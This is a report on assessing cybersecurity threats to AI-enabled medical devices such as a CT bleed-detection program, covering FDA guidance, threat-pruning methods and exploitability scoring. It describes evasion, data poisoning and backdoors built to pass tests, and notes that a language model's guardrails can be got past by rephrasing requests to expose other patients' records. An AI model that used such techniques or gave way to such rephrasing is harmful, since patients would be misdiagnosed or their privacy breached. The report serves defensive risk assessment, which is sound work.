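Suppose an attacker raises a program's miss rate from 5% to 10%. A hospital with 20 bleeds a month would expect one miss a month before the attack and two after. But an untouched program would miss two or more in about a quarter of months, so the hospital couldn't conclude anything from one month's count. Over 200 bleeds, the expected number of misses would rise from 10 to 20, and an untouched program would miss 20 or more only about three times in a thousand. That would justify an investigation, although the cause might still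 be a new scanner. Kris Huang of Innolitics considered small losses of accuracy like this more dangerous than absurd outputs, and compared them to pills that contain 90% of the intended dose.

A single wrong output does count as evidence if a tester produced it deliberately. If the tester's invisible change turns a high score into a low one, the attack works on that scan. The program's low overall error rate is not reassuring, because it applies to ordinary patients' scans and an attacker would choose which scans to alter. The attacker can cause a rare error on demand, as with FDA's example of a rare software fault.

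### Vulnerability databases and bills of materials

Checking ordinary components for known flaws is fairly routine. The team checks each entry in the software bill of materials (SBOM) against Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public register of such flaws.

Searching CVE, a public catalogue of known software flaws, covers only part of an AI-enabled device. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues searched CVE for flaws in the equipment around d-Nav, a system that recommends insulin doses. They found entries that might apply to a compatible glucose meter, the wireless connections and the phone's operating system. To find attacks on models, they had to search research papers instead. They built a tool for this, which found relevant attacks for four of the five FDA-authorised devices they tried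 it on. For a blood glucose app, the tool found a paper about a similar system in which an attacker altered mealtime readings over a radio link and so caused wrong insulin recommendations.

A paper about a similar system is weaker evidence than a CVE entry that names the product and the affected versions. Mitra and colleagues also note that manufacturers often don't disclose which type of model they use, so an outside analyst may have to guess. Better record-keeping would solve only part of the problem, because CVE works best for flaws that later versions fix. Nearly every image model is open to evasion to some degree, so a CVE entry for evasion would apply to almost all of them and list no corrected version.

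Bills of materials have improved more. An AI bill of materials lists models and datasets along with the software. Two widely used formats for software bills of materials (SBOMs) can record them, CycloneDX since version 1.5 in 2023 and SPDX since version 3.0 in 2024. FDA's recommendations are behind these formats. The February 2026 guidance still refers to a list of minimum elements from October 2021 for the contents of an SBOM, and adds each component's level of support and end-of-support date. Its section on third-party components covers software and doesn't mention models or datasets.

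A manufacturer might therefore follow those recommendations without listing the pre-trained model that its product is built on. That model is still worth recording, along with the datasets behind each version. If a vendor announces that someone tampered with its scans, the manufacturer can then see at once which versions to withdraw. But there is no public register of tampered datasets, so the manufacturer depends on the vendor to find and report the problem.

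### Models that change after release

An assessment describes a device at one point in time. If the manufacturer retrains the CT model, the new parameters may contain weaknesses that the old ones didn't, even though the code is identical. A significant change to a device may also require a new application to the FDA.

Once FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again. The plan describes which changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will carry out and test them, and what benefits and risks they bring. FDA has been developing the idea since 2019 and published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

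For the CT program, this could mean that FDA reviews the retraining process once and never reviews the models it produces. Someone who slipped bad scans into the retraining data would then only have to get past the manufacturer's own checks. The security assessment should therefore cover both the current model and the retraining process, including where new scans come from, who can change the verdicts and which test results would block a release.

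A device that retrained itself in use would have even fewer checks. In the Innolitics discussion, Giese recalled an FDA speaker saying in 2024 that no device with automatic training had been cleared, though Giese added that this might have changed since.

Manufacturers also need to watch for drift, even in locked models. FDA's AI draft says a monitoring plan might track changes in patients' characteristics, how common a disease is, the input data, and how people use the device, as well as corrupted data such as missing values or duplicate records. FDA generally doesn't require such a plan for a 510(k), an application showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, unless the rules for that type of device require it. FDA may require a plan for new types of device and for those that need full premarket approval.

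Hancock expected monitoring to be difficult in many cases. The manufacturer of the CT program, for instance, can't measure its accuracy unless hospitals send back the radiologists' verdicts. It can more easily monitor the scans themselves, such as by tracking their average brightness. To catch an intruder who darkens the scans gradually, it should compare them with the scans used in testing, not with the previous week's.

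FDA recommends updating the risk documents whenever new threats, vulnerabilities, assets or harmful effects come to light. If hospitals run different versions, the manufacturer should assess a vulnerability's effect on each of them. Retraining on scans from the same sources, with the same checks, doesn't by itself give an attacker new access, so a short recorded review may be enough. Other changes should reopen particular ratings:

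| Change to the CT program | What to rate again |
|---|---|
| A new hospital or vendor supplies training scans | Exploitability of poisoning |
| The manufacturer builds on a different pre-trained model | Exploitability of poisoning through that model |
| The model moves from the server to computers in hospitals | Exploitability of model stealing and white-box evasion |
| Users can see exact scores instead of only a reordered worklist | Exploitability of evasion and membership inference |
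| Radiologists no longer read low-scoring scans the same day | Severity of any attack that lowers scores |
| Researchers publish an easier attack on similar models | Exploitability of that attack |
| Accuracy falls and nobody can explain why | Exploitability of input tampering, and of poisoning if the version is new |

### The replace-the-model test

Shrestha proposed checking whether a recommendation is really about AI by replacing the model with a conventional algorithm, however complicated, and seeing whether the recommendation still applies. If it does, ordinary cybersecurity guidance should already cover it.

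The test was aimed at a passage in FDA's AI draft that asks manufacturers to explain how their security testing, including at least fuzz testing and penetration testing, addresses the model's risks. In fuzz testing, engineers send a program malformed or unexpected inputs to see whether it fails, and in penetration testing they try to break in. Stevens found it odd that AI should trigger either one. Hancock gave the example of an internet address that forwards images to a model. If users can reach it without the right credentials, that is a flaw no matter what processes the images.

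The sceptics were largely right about these two tests, since FDA's general cybersecurity guidance already recommends both. Giese thought a cloud-hosted web application like the CT program would be very unlikely to avoid penetration testing anyway. He took the draft to mean that the usual tests should also cover risks related to the model. Huang added that, because the draft calls for an explanation, a manufacturer could say why a particular test makes no sense for its device.

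Huang also gave a counterexample, the guardrails meant to stop a language model from giving certain outputs. A user with access to only some patients' records might rephrase a question until the model reveals someone else's, or get it to enter an order without the confirmed diagnosis it is supposed to require. Rewording a request won't get past a conventional program that checks permissions before it retrieves a record. Shrestha agreed that guardrails made sense as a target for penetration testing, but wondered what would count as a guardrail in a model that outlines structures in medical images.

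Jim Luker raised adversarial testing for image models, and Huang agreed that trying altered images might be reasonable. Ordinary fuzz testing is a poor substitute because its random changes don't imitate an attacker's deliberate ones.

Suppose a hand-written rule that looks for unusually bright patches replaced the CT model. The risks to the login page, the database and the backups would stay the same. Darkening the scans would still cause missed bleeds, and an attacker could still hide a bleed by dimming the bright patch. But engineers could read the rule and work out what would fool it, which they can't do with the model's parameters. Poisoning and membership inference would disappear if nobody used patient data to set the rule's thresholds.

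An attacker would often get in the same way whether the device used AI or ordinary software. In earlier work, Mitra and colleagues examined 15 AI-enabled devices and judged that 11 were susceptible to false data, which an attacker could inject through connected equipment without compromising the device itself. They based this on known vulnerabilities and possible routes of attack, not on successful break-ins.

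The case for assessing AI-enabled devices differently from ordinary software is strongest for those with language models. In February 2025, Giese thought it would be a long time before anyone had to test whether an AI agent in a medical device could be fooled. When FDA released its discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026, it said devices using the technology may introduce risks that neither traditional software nor other AI-enabled devices have. Taylor reports that drafting guidance on generative AI is one of the agency's top priorities for the coming year. A manufacturer developing a device with a language model now could use Huang's two examples as its first penetration test cases.

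## How do engineering teams shorten the list of threats?

After applying STRIDE to its diagrams and reading FDA's examples, a team may have several dozen threats for one product. Engineers usually discard some of them before rating any, relying partly on judgement and partly on facts about the design. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss later because a discarded threat gets neither a rating nor a control.

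### One firm's discussion

In the February 2025 discussion at Innolitics, engineers shortened the list of threats by judgement. Matt Hancock went through FDA's seven examples and asked how each might arise in the firm's projects. FDA hadn't always spelled out the attack, so he sometimes had to guess. For instance, he took performance drift to mean that an attacker sends a device a lot of unrelated data and the device retrains on it without any checks. Most of the training-time threats didn't seem to apply to the firm's usual projects, which don't retrain automatically.

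Others doubted the threat of data poisoning for different reasons. Reece Stevens gave it a low priority because he thought an attacker would need to understand a model better than its developers to steer its predictions through the training data. J. David Giese had never seen such an attack, and he recalled that another FDA guidance, on weighing benefits and risks, asks manufacturers to concentrate on risks that have occurred. Joshua Tzucker answered that poisoning had already happened outside medicine. He recalled a study in which poisoning took only about 0.001% of the training data.

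Stevens's reason is the weakest of these. It fits attackers who compute their poisoned data, but an attacker can add false labels with little knowledge of the model. Giese's reason has some merit, but attackers design backdoors to pass the manufacturer's tests, so a backdoor could go unreported for years, whereas a ransomware victim usually finds out quickly. Hancock's reason is better because anyone can check whether a device retrains automatically. However, it rules out only one route of attack, and an attacker could still tamper with the data at a vendor.

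Hancock also wondered whether a manufacturer could declare its training process outside the cyber device and so avoid documenting controls for it. That would be hard to justify, because the threat models FDA asks for in its cybersecurity guidance cover the supply chain and manufacturing.

Later, Hancock asked first whether the threat is likely enough to include in the assessment and, if so, whether it is severe enough to need a control. (In the transcript, he also asks in between whether it is "explainable" enough, but "exploitable" would make more sense.) As an example, he said he wouldn't have to worry about poisoning if a trusted supplier handed over the data on a thumb drive. That conclusion is hasty, because hand delivery prevents tampering over a network but doesn't undo anything that happened at the supplier's office.

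He ended by advising teams to consider every threat and record that they did, but not to add a control for every risk someone can imagine. All nine participants worked for one consultancy, and other firms may well decide differently which threats need controls.

### A written rule for dropping threats

Giese's guide includes a written rule for this step. Once the team has listed the STRIDE threats for each part of the system, it eliminates or refines those that are highly improbable or impossible to verify:

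- If the threat is likely to affect patient safety, keep it.
- If it is unlikely to affect patient safety and is difficult to verify, consider removing it.
- If the team has already mitigated it and it is easy to verify, keep it.

The third part keeps threats that the team has already dealt with, presumably because such an entry takes little work and lets a reviewer see a working control and the test that supports it.

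Under this rule, the maker of the CT program would keep model backdoors on its list of threats because a missed bleed harms a patient, even though no test can rule out every backdoor. It would also keep password guessing if the program already locks accounts after several wrong attempts. It could remove membership inference, because that attack doesn't change anyone's treatment and is hard to test for conclusively.

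The rule works less well for privacy. Theft of patient data rarely affects safety, so a team that applied the second part mechanically could remove a serious privacy threat just because it was hard to verify. Giese only says to "consider" removing such threats, and a team could reasonably add a rule that threats of large personal data loss always stay on the list. The rule also doesn't cover a threat that is unlikely to affect safety, easy to verify and not yet mitigated.

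A team can also leave out threats before it applies any rule. Giese's worked example is a radiology program much like the CT program, with six components and five connections. Considering all six STRIDE categories for each component and connection would produce 66 entries. Giese instead uses STRIDE-per-element, a variant in which the type of element determines which categories to consider. A running program gets all six, a connection or data store gets three (tampering, information disclosure and denial of service), and an external system gets two (spoofing and repudiation). This leaves 37 entries.

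Only one of the 37 entries mentions the AI model. It describes an attacker who compromises the software that builds and releases new versions and uses it to send out a modified model. Poisoning doesn't appear because the diagram has no component for training data. Yet the example includes a cloud store that keeps patients' scans partly for improving the algorithm, and someone who altered those scans could poison the next version. Giese's entry for tampering with the store mentions only corrupted historical data. The omission does no harm in an example written to illustrate a format, but a real team could make the same one. Adding the training data to the diagram as a data store would put poisoning on the list as a tampering threat.

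Teams can also group threats without dropping any. Giese traces individual threats to broader security risks, so the list of risks is shorter than the threat table. For a device that is genuinely offline, he recommends explaining why cloud, remote-access and network threats don't apply, so that the team can concentrate on realistic ones such as malicious USB drives, tampered updates and unauthorised physical access.

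### How experts work without a set method

For *There are rabbit holes I want to go down* (2024), Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues watched medical device security experts look for threats. Between January 2022 and July 2023, they interviewed 12 people who worked for or advised manufacturers, most with at least a decade of experience. Half had started in device development and half in general cybersecurity.

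Manufacturers wouldn't share their real threat models, so the researchers invented three devices modelled on products with known vulnerabilities: an insulin pump linked to a glucose monitor, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer. Each expert received diagrams of two devices, chosen at random, and had up to 30 minutes on each to name threats and countermeasures while thinking aloud. The researchers didn't prescribe a method. Two of them then coded the transcripts and refined their categories until they agreed closely.

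The experts considered roughly the standard threat modelling questions (what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the result is good enough), but in no fixed order. Some looked at a component and proposed a countermeasure before naming any threat. In 11 of the 24 sessions, they moved around the system ad hoc, mixing approaches as ideas came to them. In six, they followed a use case, such as a surgeon operating the robot, from end to end. In another six, they went through the components one by one, and in one session they went through connected pairs. Half of the experts changed their approach between the first device and the second. One consultant said that formal threat modelling stopped them from pursuing some lines of thought.

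The 12 experts shortened the list of threats mainly by looking at what the device does for the patient. One director of product security gave the example of servers that analyse data in the background without affecting what a surgical robot does to the patient. An attack on them might expose patient data, but it wouldn't pose a safety risk. Eleven of the experts raised safety when discussing threats. The experts also relied heavily on experience, even with unfamiliar devices. One who didn't know surgical robots at all began with open network ports, because manufacturers tend to leave some open for sending out patches.

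This way of working left gaps, and Thompson and colleagues saw no expert check the finished threat model for them. Only two experts mentioned that one attack might harm many patients at once, although FDA asks manufacturers to analyse this. Other apparent gaps were less serious. For example, only five of the 12 experts named elevation of privilege as a threat, but all of them proposed controls on what each user may do, which would address it.

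The researchers argue that a strict sequence can get in the way of brainstorming, but they didn't measure how complete the results were, so the study doesn't show whether ad hoc work finds more threats than a systematic review. They recommend that threat modelling software suggest threats related to whatever the user is looking at, broaden its suggestions only when the user seems stuck, and specifically prompt the user to consider harm to many patients. A paper checklist could work similarly if the team brainstorms first and then uses the list to find what it missed.

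That check probably matters more for attacks on AI models, because fewer engineers have experience of them. Hancock didn't know the names for some of FDA's examples until he prepared his talk. Thompson and colleagues finished their interviews before FDA's AI draft came out, and their results don't cover attacks on models, so this is an inference from how the experts worked.

The experts also did not face the deadlines and budgets of a real project. Thompson and colleagues expect that people under such pressures might discount more threats. They also cite earlier research in which people using STRIDE, mostly students, made assumptions mainly to exclude threats and save effort. Such an assumption can be sound, but if the team doesn't write it down, they may not notice when it stops being true.

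### Who trains the model, who runs it and what data it holds

OWASP's *AI Security Overview* replaces some of this judgement with questions of fact. OWASP is an open community that publishes free guidance on software security, and the overview is part of its AI Exchange, a catalogue of threats to AI systems and the controls for each. The catalogue's main table has 16 categories of AI-specific threat, plus two for ordinary attacks on the surrounding software and on the development environment. OWASP asks users to use a decision tree to find out which threats apply in theory, and then to consider whether the impact would justify treating them.

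One question is who trains the model. A manufacturer that trains its own has to consider poisoning, including poisoned data from a third party. Poisoning therefore stays on the list in OWASP's tree for the projects that Hancock described, whether or not they retrain automatically. If a supplier trained the model, the manufacturer considers whether the model might arrive already poisoned. It then mostly has to choose a trustworthy supplier and verify that the model is authentic.

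Teams also ask who runs the model. A manufacturer that runs it has to consider an attacker who breaks in and changes the deployed model. If the supplier runs it, the supplier has to prevent this, and the manufacturer needs assurance that the supplier does so.

Teams can rule out some threats by asking whether the training data and the inputs are sensitive. If the training data isn't sensitive, they don't need to defend against model inversion. They need to consider membership inference only if belonging to the training set is itself sensitive. OWASP's overview notes that teams often protect against threats that don't matter to them.

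The effect depends heavily on the product. The CT program's maker trained the model from scratch on patient scans and runs it on its own server. Another maker might offer a program that checks a CT scanner's image quality every morning using a scan of a plastic test object. That maker could license a finished model from a supplier, which also runs it, with no patient data involved at any stage. Both models return only a score.

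| OWASP threat category | CT program | Test-object program |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, direct and indirect (2 categories) | Drop: no language model | Drop: no language model |
| Malicious code in the model's output | Drop: output is a score | Drop: output is a score |
| Poisoning of training data; tampering with the model during development (2) | Keep | Drop: the supplier trains the model |
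| Poisoned model from a supplier | Drop: no outside model | Keep: check the supplier |
| Tampering with the deployed model | Keep | Keep: check the supplier |
| Evasion | Keep | Keep |
| Training data appearing in the output | Drop: a score can't contain a scan | Drop: a score can't contain a scan |
| Model inversion and membership inference | Keep inversion; drop membership inference if the training set is a general set of head scans | Drop: no personal data |
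| Leak of training data during development | Keep | Drop: the supplier trains the model |
| Model theft by queries, from the running system or during development (3) | Keep | Drop: not the maker's model |
| Leak of input data | Keep | Drop: inputs aren't sensitive |
| Overuse that exhausts computing resources | Keep | Keep |

The list for the test-object program falls from 16 categories to four, and the maker would handle two of those mainly through its supplier. The CT program still has 11. Its maker trains the model, runs it and holds patients' scans, so the three answers remove almost no categories. Most of the categories that were removed don't apply because the model returns a single number and doesn't use a language model.

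In the table, "drop" sometimes leaves the maker with a different task. If the supplier of the test-object model trained it on poisoned data, the program would still give wrong results, and the maker would still be responsible for them. OWASP warns that model suppliers are often not very open about their security. If a supplier won't explain how it handles a threat, the maker can accept the risk, add its own protection or choose another supplier.

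The tree also leaves some threats on the list that are possible but pointless, so OWASP suggests asking what an attacker would gain. Its example is a model that diagnoses skin diseases from photographs. A patient normally has no interest in a wrong diagnosis and little control over the picture. But a patient who wants compensation from a restaurant might paint on a rash and claim the food caused it.

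This example considers only the patient as a possible attacker. FDA suggests assuming that the hospital network is hostile, in which case someone else could alter the CT program's scans. The maker would therefore have to keep evasion on the list, even though patients have no reason to attempt it, and consider the attacker's motives and opportunities when rating the threat.

### A threat list for medical devices

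OWASP wrote its tree for AI systems of every kind, whereas *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (2025), usually called CR515, is specific to medical devices. This 26-page consensus report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for medical technology, covers threats that arise from data collection through to maintenance. According to AAMI (2026), its Artificial Intelligence Committee produced the report to fill gaps in industry guidance. Arnett reports that FDA included it in an update to its list of recognised standards that took effect on 19 February 2026. Recognition gives manufacturers a reference that FDA reviewers know, but it doesn't make the report mandatory.

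The law firm Hogan Lovells summarises the report, CR515, in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. CR515 describes 15 types of threat across the life of a model, including poisoning, evasion, model inversion, membership inference and compromised machine-learning libraries. It supplements SW96, the AAMI standard for managing security risk, with advice on threat modelling, linking risks to patient safety and choosing mitigations for each stage of the model's life.

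CR515's fifteen types are about twice as many as FDA's seven examples, so a team that consults it starts with a longer list. Consulting it may still be worthwhile because it includes attacks on output integrity, in which someone changes a model's prediction, and FDA's examples have no separate entry for these. An intruder could lower the CT program's score after the model has computed it and before it reaches the worklist. The intruder wouldn't need to know anything about AI, and the patient would wait just as long as after a successful evasion attack. A team that had gone through its connections with STRIDE should already have found this threat as tampering.

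Hogan Lovells also reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA's cybersecurity questions about AI devices, including about data poisoning and access to personal data. Some of the questions were about products whose only connection is a USB port. The firm gives no figures and advises companies on their FDA applications, so its account is only a rough indication. Still, it suggests a manufacturer should be ready to explain why a threat is missing from its assessment.

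A short entry for each dropped threat would usually be enough, if it states a fact that a reviewer can check and says what would change the answer. For the CT program, the entries might read:

| Dropped threat | Reason | Reconsider if |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The model processes scans as pixels and returns one score | The maker adds a language model, for example to draft reports |
| Poisoned model from a supplier | The maker's engineers trained every version from scratch | A new version builds on a pre-trained model |
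| Membership inference | The training set is a general set of head scans, so belonging to it reveals no diagnosis | The maker trains a version only on patients with one disease |

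## How is the likelihood of an attack judged?

Once a team decides which threats to keep on the list, it has to judge how easily someone could carry out each one. Counts of past attacks are little help.

### Why past frequency is a poor guide

Suppose 1,000 hospitals have used the CT program for three years without an attack. If attacks occurred at random like hardware faults, those 3,000 hospital-years would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one per 1,000 hospital-years. But that calculation assumes that hospital-years are independent and that the rate is constant, and neither is true of deliberate attacks. All 1,000 hospitals depend on the same server, so an attacker who finds a flaw in it can affect them all on the same day. The attacker can also choose when to strike, such as on a holiday weekend.

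The likelihood of an attack can also change within weeks. Mahler, Elovici and Shahar (2020), in *A New Methodology for Information Security Risk Assessment for Medical Devices*, describe how hackers leaked an attack tool for Windows in April 2017. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used it to infect more than 200,000 devices in over 150 countries, including imaging machines in British hospitals. A forecast based on incidents up to March would have missed the attack.

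Even large counts of security incidents may be of little use in judging how likely an attack on one product is. The US Veterans Health Administration reported blocking more than 76 million intrusion attempts in January 2016, and finding three infected medical devices. Neither figure gives the chance that someone will attack a particular device next year.

Records also depend on who reports. FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification Decision* counts the medical device vulnerabilities in US government advisories. The count averaged about one a month from October 2013 to late December 2016, when FDA published its guidance on handling vulnerabilities after release, and about four a month from then until March 2019. The number of companies involved rose from six to 24. The increase more likely reflects more reporting than a sudden fourfold decline in device security. Records of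 attacks on AI models are even more limited.

### Exploitability instead of probability

For this reason, FDA asks for exploitability ratings, and it offers two ways to make them before release. The manufacturer can assume the worst case and add suitable controls, or justify a more moderate rating that holds for the device's whole life.

A moderate rating has to allow for attacks becoming easier. If a penetration tester exploits a flaw before release, FDA expects attackers to become more able to do so over the years. It also wants manufacturers to design out any flaw in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog. Attackers already use the flaws on this US government list, so there is no point debating the likelihood of an attack.

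The worst-case option is simple, but it ignores differences in likelihood. Mahler and colleagues describe a 2017 scoring system for medical devices that sets the likelihood of every attack to 1. The system then ranks threats by severity alone, so an attack that requires a stolen parameter file and months of work can rank above one that requires only guessing a password.

A common objection to exploitability is that it ignores motive. An easy attack that nobody wants to carry out gets a high rating, and the manufacturer may spend money preventing it that would do more good elsewhere. For instance, someone with access to the hospital network could probably darken every CT scan slightly, but it is hard to see who would gain.

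One reply is that the manufacturer rarely knows who will want to attack. Mahler and colleagues mention that Dick Cheney, then US vice president, had the wireless function of his implanted defibrillator disabled in 2007 because he feared terrorists might target him. The motive depended on who the patient was, which the device's designers couldn't have known. Motives can also appear after release without any change to the design.

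Another reply is that some attackers don't choose their victims. WannaCry spread to any vulnerable Windows computer it could reach, so nobody needed a reason to disable a particular scanner. This reply is convincing for passwords, unpatched software and other weaknesses that the device shares with ordinary computers, but much less so for evasion, because an attacker has to prepare altered scans for a particular kind of model.

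The objection is therefore partly right about attacks on AI models. A sensible compromise is to record motive beside the exploitability rating, not as part of it. The team can then use motive to decide which of two equally exploitable threats to work on first, and can revise its judgment of motive without redoing the technical analysis.

### CVSS and the MITRE rubric

The best-known rating method is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which an international association of security teams called FIRST maintains. In version 3.1, four metrics describe exploitability. Each answer has a fixed number:

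| Metric | What it asks | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | From where can the attacker reach the flaw? | Network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; local 0.55; physical contact 0.20 |
| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions beyond the attacker's control? | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access rights must the attacker already have? | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
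| User interaction | Must someone else do something? | None 0.85; required 0.62 |

The exploitability score is the product of the four numbers and a constant:

exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction

The highest possible score is about 3.9. (The numbers for low and high privileges are larger if the attack affects components beyond the vulnerable one, which CVSS calls a change of scope.)

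CVSS combines exploitability with the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability to produce a base score from 0 to 10. FIRST calls the base score "severity", although it includes exploitability. A team that uses the base score as its likelihood rating and then rates severity separately counts impact twice. Using only the exploitability part for likelihood avoids this.

The numbers also look more precise than they are. As FDA points out in its evidence summary, the answers are ordered categories to which CVSS assigns numbers. A score of 3 doesn't mean that an attack is twice as easy as one with a score of 1.5.

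CVSS was designed for office computer systems. *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (Coley and Chase, 2019), which the research organisation MITRE developed under contract to FDA, turns each metric into a decision tree of questions. For the attack vector, the analyst first asks whether the attacker can use a communication protocol. If the device uses ordinary internet protocols, the answer is "network", even if the attacker must already be inside the hospital and a firewall stands in the way. Wi-Fi counts as "adjacent". A radio link with a range of up to about 10 feet, such as Bluetooth Low Energy, counts as "local". When the analyst doesn't know an answer, the analyst assumes the worst case.

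Coley and Chase also tell analysts to rate each vulnerability by itself. If an attacker has to break into a hospital computer before exploiting a flaw in the device, analysts rate the device flaw as if the break-in had already succeeded. This suits a flaw in a known product, but it can make a long attack look easy if the team rates only the last step. For a threat with several steps, the team should state which steps it assumes have already succeeded.

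FDA has qualified the rubric as a tool only for disclosing vulnerabilities in devices already on the market, and only with CVSS version 3.0. A manufacturer can still use the rubric before release, but shouldn't cite the qualification as proof that the rubric is valid for that purpose.

### Attack feasibility in vehicles

The vehicle industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, uses the term "attack feasibility". One of the methods it describes considers how much effort an attacker would need, under five headings. An annex offers example points for each:

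| Factor | Example points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a month 4; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke items 9 |

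A total of 13 points or fewer means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. More points mean a harder attack, so the scale runs in the opposite direction to CVSS.

The factors in the points method suit AI-specific attacks fairly well. Training a substitute model takes time and expertise, and knowing how the manufacturer prepares its scans counts as knowledge of the product. CVSS does not score any of these separately. The weakness of the points method is that a team has to guess how long an attack would take, and changing the guess from one month to six adds 13 points, more than any other factor can contribute.

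### Likelihood from catalogued attack patterns

Mahler and colleagues try to reduce the number of guesses. Their method, TLDR, uses CAPEC, a public catalogue of several hundred general attack patterns, such as jamming a signal or tampering with a file. Experts estimate the likelihood of each relevant pattern once. The likelihood of a specific attack is then the average likelihood of the patterns it uses.

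The researchers applied this to CT, MRI, ultrasound and other imaging machines. They listed 23 possible attacks and matched them to eight catalogued patterns and a ninth they created for interference with sensors or surrounding hardware. Four heads of information security at large healthcare organisations rated the nine patterns from 0 to 5. Targeted malware got the highest average, 4.5, and jamming the lowest, 1.75.

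One of the 23 attacks links scans to the wrong patients. It uses targeted malware (4.5), data collection from common storage locations (3.75) and file tampering (3). These three scores average 3.75 out of 5, or 0.75.

Averaging makes sense if the patterns are alternative ways of doing the same thing, which is how Mahler and colleagues justify it. In this example the patterns look more like successive steps, because the malware has to find the files and then change them. If an attacker must complete every step, the attack can't be more likely than its least likely step, so the result here could be at most 0.6.

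To test the method, the researchers had the same four experts estimate the likelihood of all 23 attacks directly, before seeing the patterns. The pattern-based estimates were 0.13 higher on average, a statistically significant difference. When the researchers subtracted 0.13 from each pattern-based estimate, the difference disappeared. They take this as support for the method's validity, but subtracting the average difference would remove it however poor the individual estimates were.

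Mahler and colleagues also compared how the two approaches ranked the attacks. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse order. The correlations between the pattern-based estimates and each expert's direct estimates were 0.41, 0.37, 0.37 and −0.37. Three of these are modest, and the fourth expert tended to rank the attacks in the opposite order, though they describe the result as strong agreement. The plain average of the experts' direct estimates had correlations of 0.27, 0.84, 0.14 and 0.45, which are higher for two of the four experts, but each expert's own estimates had contributed to that average.

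TLDR saves work, since nine estimates replace 23 and a team can reuse them for the next device. The experiment doesn't show that TLDR's estimates are more accurate than direct ones, because no true likelihoods were available for comparison.

### One evasion attack, three ratings

In a hypothetical attack, someone alters a head scan on its way from the scanner to the CT program so that the model gives a bleed a low score. The attacker has no account on the program and prepares the change on a substitute model.

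Under CVSS, the attack vector is "network" because the scan travels over ordinary internet protocols. Complexity is high because the attacker must get between the scanner and the server and have a substitute that resembles the real model. The attack requires no privileges, and no user interaction if the scanner sends its scans automatically. The score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 2.2. Guessing a weak administrator password over the internet would score 3.9.

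Using the vehicle method, a team might estimate that an attack would take an expert (6 points) up to six months (17) and require restricted knowledge of how the program prepares scans (3), a moderate window of opportunity (4) and standard computers (0). The total is 30, which means the attack has very low feasibility.

TLDR already lists altering the results of a scan, with a likelihood of 0.75, the same as for linking scans to the wrong patients. Of the 23 attacks, only ransomware has a higher likelihood, at 0.9.

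| Method | Result for the evasion attack | Position on the method's own scale |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS exploitability | 2.2 out of 3.9 | Middle |
| ISO/SAE 21434 points | 30 | Lowest category |
| TLDR | 0.75 out of 1 | Joint second of 23 attacks |

The three results differ so much partly because the methods measure different things. CVSS mainly accounts for access, while the vehicle method also accounts for the work of preparing the attack. The TLDR entry covers any alteration of a scan, including crude ones, and none of its nine patterns involves fooling a model. For evasion itself, the vehicle method gives the most informative result, because a reader can see which estimates produced it and challenge them. The TLDR figure is more useful as a reminder that an intruder who can alter scans has simpler options.

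Assumptions affect the result as much as the choice of method does. If the team follows FDA's suggestion and assumes that an adversary already controls the hospital network, the window of opportunity becomes unlimited and the vehicle total falls to 26, which is still rated very low. Under CVSS, the same assumption removes one of the two reasons for calling the attack complex. If the team also assumed that the attacker had a suitable substitute model, the score would rise to 3.9, the same as the weak password's score.

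### How far raters disagree

People who use the same method often give different answers. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users, who had an average of six and a half years' experience with the system, to each rate four vulnerabilities from a set of eight.

One of the vulnerabilities let an attacker intercept traffic between two parties, much like the evasion attack above. About 60% of participants chose "network" as the attack vector, as the official documents instruct, and nearly 30% chose "adjacent". Another vulnerability involved malicious code stored on a web page that runs when someone visits. 58% said the attack required user interaction, and most of the rest said it didn't. Some counted an ordinary visit as user interaction, while others thought the attacker needed no special cooperation from the victim.

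Raters could have the same dispute over the CT example if a technician has to press a button to send each scan. If a rater chose "adjacent" and "required" for the evasion attack, its exploitability score would fall from 2.2 to 1.2.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their original vulnerabilities again, and 68% of these participants put at least one in a different severity category. Depending on the vulnerability, between about a third and just over half of those who rated it again changed its category.

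Experience had no measurable effect on how often participants chose the correct answers. Those who consulted the CVSS documents while rating did better, but about 30% of all participants had never read them. One participant admitted choosing "physical" as the attack vector just to lower the total score to a level that seemed right.

These results probably overstate the disagreement for a typical vulnerability, because Wunder and colleagues chose metrics and cases that experts had already called difficult. The participants also worked from short descriptions, whereas a manufacturer knows its own product. But the researchers left out complexity and privileges because they depended too much on context, so the study doesn't measure disagreement on half of the exploitability metrics.

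FDA's evidence summary compares the ratings that two US government bodies gave to the same medical device vulnerabilities. The two bodies agreed on the attack vector in 82% of cases, on complexity in 76%, on privileges in 80% and on user interaction in 95%. If the disagreements were independent, they would agree on all four only about 47% of the time.

The MITRE rubric may help teams rate vulnerabilities consistently. In trials with four manufacturers, pairs of teams from the same company used it to rate three vulnerabilities, and both teams chose the same severity category each time. Participants said the questions made them think more systematically. But the trials were very small, and FDA compared the teams with two separate government bodies rather than with similar teams working without the rubric, so colleagues who know the same product might have agreed anyway.

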